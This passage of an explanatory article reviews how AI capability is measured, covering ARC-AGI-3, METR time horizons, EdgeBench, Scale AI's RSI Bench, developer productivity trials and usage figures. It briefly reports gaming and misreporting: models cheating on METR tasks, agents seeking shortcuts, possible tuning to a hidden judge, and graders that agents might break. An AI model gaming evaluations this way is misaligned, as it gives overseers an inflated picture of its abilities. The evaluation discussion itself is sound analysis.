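Part of such a gap can come from the software around the model. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. When the software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI found that two similar memory settings roughly tripled the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With the better memory and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

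The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 unpublished games in the set. Testing people cost much less per game. The foundation paid about 500 members of the public $115 per 90-minute session, or roughly $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

A lab could train for games like these. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could prepare for the older puzzles by training on millions of synthetic ones that it had written and correctly solved itself, enough to cover most of the kinds of puzzle on the test. The foundation believes that leading models had such practice, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

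For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the unpublished games deliberately different from the 25 public ones, which guards against preparation that fits particular games. In one early trial, researchers wrote custom software that raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model still scored 0% on another game. Making the games different is a weaker defence against a lab that generates thousands of varied games with the same grid and controls. The public games are easier to prepare for. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on all 25, but cautions that the models were released after the games, so the games may have been in their training data.

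Outsiders cannot tell how much of the jump between July and September came from practice on similar games. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, so it was evidently working out how the games behaved. A model could learn to do this from similar games or from programming. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not consider it proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

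### Time horizons

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. A model with a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.7 would complete half of the eight-hour tasks, 80% of the two-hour tasks and 20% of the 32-hour tasks. A horizon of one working day therefore does not mean that the model can reliably do a day's work.

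The longest horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. For 2019 to 2025, METR had estimated a doubling time of 196 days, or about 3.6-fold growth a year.

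The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval was so wide because the model had nearly saturated the tasks, few of them were very long, and METR had often estimated how long people would need for the long ones instead of timing them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

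A steady doubling of the time horizon also does not mean that ability grows in equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for models than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

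METR says capability is getting harder to measure, and the cost of long tasks is one likely reason. METR has paid software developers $50 to $150 an hour in other research. At those rates, one person's attempt at a 27-hour task would cost about $1,350 to $4,050, and a good estimate requires attempts by several people. Cheating by models adds more uncertainty, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Work that requires judgement is harder still to score. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They also saw models improve on the hard-to-score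 tasks, but the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

Training on similar tasks can still inflate scores that have been converted into hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a lab could train on similar material, perhaps unintentionally. Long programming tasks with automatic graders are also among the training environments that labs buy most. If this training helps models more on METR's tasks than on other long projects, the horizon will overstate the growth in the length of other projects that models can complete.

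### Projects that run for days

Some newer benchmarks give an agent time to improve its work and measure how far it gets. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) presents 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and other fields, which took human experts an average of 57 hours each. Five models each attempted every task in three separate 12-hour runs, and could submit work to a hidden judge and revise it after feedback. Including some longer runs, the study used about 38,000 hours of agent time.

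Averaged over all the tasks, the scores closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score after t hours and S_max is the ceiling it approaches. The model reaches half of that ceiling after t_mid hours, and β determines how abruptly it improves. If S_max is 60, t_mid is three hours and β is 1, the model scores 30 after three hours and 48 after 12. A successor that learned twice as fast, with a t_mid of 1.5 hours, would score 40 after three hours and about 53 after 12.

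The ByteDance researchers estimate that learning speed has doubled about every three months. That is close to METR's doubling time, but the estimate uses only models released between September 2025 and the middle of 2026, long enough for about three doublings. The curve's precise fit, which they emphasise, is less impressive than it sounds because the score counts each agent's best result so far, so it can never fall, and averaging 134 irregular records produces a smooth line. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. Agents also did better when they kept working on one attempt than when they started again several times. This finding is more useful because it suggests that the agents used what they had learned.

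Developers can practise on the 51 tasks that ByteDance has published. An agent might also tune its work to the judge during the test, because its feedback comes from the same hidden evaluation that determines its score.

Scale AI's RSI Bench, released on 2 December 2026, is closer to the work of AI labs. Its name refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. The agent starts from a working solution, the baseline, and tries to improve it with up to 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A hidden test then gives

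score = (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) score agents by how much of the possible improvement over a baseline they achieve. On one task the baseline solves 11% of problems, so an agent that solves 74% gains 63 of the remaining 89 points and scores 71%. Of the 13 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score, at 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They describe agents that stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

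The 29.7% score does not show what share of an AI researcher's job the model can do. The best possible result is a theoretical limit, such as 100% accuracy or zero loss, and may be unreachable. Zero loss would mean predicting every word of a text with certainty, which no model or person can do. If the pre-training tasks use zero loss as the limit, even excellent work would score low. Scale AI also included only tasks that were still hard for leading models. Scores from human researchers under the same time limits would show how much achievable work the models leave undone.

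RSI Bench adds information that other tests of the same models don't provide. GPT-6 Astra scored 27 points more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, but the two are about level on RSI Bench, at 25 to 26%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored almost five points more on RSI Bench than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, an improvement that ARC-AGI-3 could not measure because its scores had no room left to rise.

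Each model makes three attempts at every task, which could take up to 1,620 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $4,900, plus the cost of running the model. Before accepting a task, Scale AI has agents try to break the task's grader. It later scores each submission in a clean environment. These precautions make cheating harder, but a lab could still train its models on similar research problems. Such training might also produce better research agents.

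### Trials of AI assistance

A model can do well on all of these tests and still not help people with their own work. Randomised trials directly measure whether it helps. For its 2025 study, METR asked experienced programmers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average time between the two groups is probably due to AI and not to easier tasks.

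The study covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. AI made them slower. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks, and in February 2026 METR published the results alongside the earlier ones:

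| Developers | Trial began | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first study | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

These results only partly match the benchmark trend. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was already about an hour, yet AI was slowing these developers down. One likely reason is that benchmark tasks are self-contained, whereas the developers knew their projects well and had to meet the projects' standards. By the end of the year horizons had grown to about five hours, and the results for the returning developers had also improved. The two intervals overlap only slightly, but six of the original 16 developers did not take part again.

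METR considers the later figures very weak evidence of how much AI helped, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. For example, suppose AI cuts five of a developer's tasks from ten hours to eight and five others from 20 hours to two. The total falls from 150 hours to 50, a saving of 67%. If the developer enters only the first five tasks, the measured saving will be 20%.

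METR therefore thinks the true benefit was probably larger than it measured. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives this some support. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers ran several agents at once, so they could not say how long each task took. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

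A lab can't easily train for such a trial, because the developers choose tasks from their own work and no automatic grader decides whether they have finished. A company that ran its own trial could still choose favourable tasks or publish only favourable results. Trials are too slow and imprecise to rank similar models. The widest interval in METR's second trial spanned 47 percentage points, even though METR paid $50 an hour, a rate at which 800 two-hour tasks would cost $80,000. By the time METR published the results, developers had newer tools.

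METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials, which might persuade more people to work without AI. It could also give all developers the same tasks, which would stop them from holding any back but make the work less like what they normally do. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. That would stop developers from picking tasks to suit the rules, but those who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join.

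### Usage, revenue and self-reports

Figures on usage, revenue and time saved are much easier to collect, but they do not show what would have happened without AI. METR mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes about 4% of the changes on GitHub. That is good evidence that programmers use it, but the count can rise without more useful work being done, because an agent can write longer code than necessary or split one change into several.

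Revenue is stronger evidence that a product is useful than free use is, because paying customers expect the product to be worth its price. But revenue can also grow because a company signs up more customers for an unchanged model, or because employers buy AI tools before they know whether the tools help. A developer can raise usage by cutting prices or building its model into popular software. Growth in revenue or usage therefore doesn't establish that a model has improved, since marketing can also cause it.

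People's own estimates of how much AI helps them address the question more directly, but they can be badly wrong. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. Value also differs from speed, since someone may use AI to do extra work they would otherwise have skipped. Estimates of speed can be wrong too, as developers in METR's first trial greatly overestimated how much AI would speed them up.
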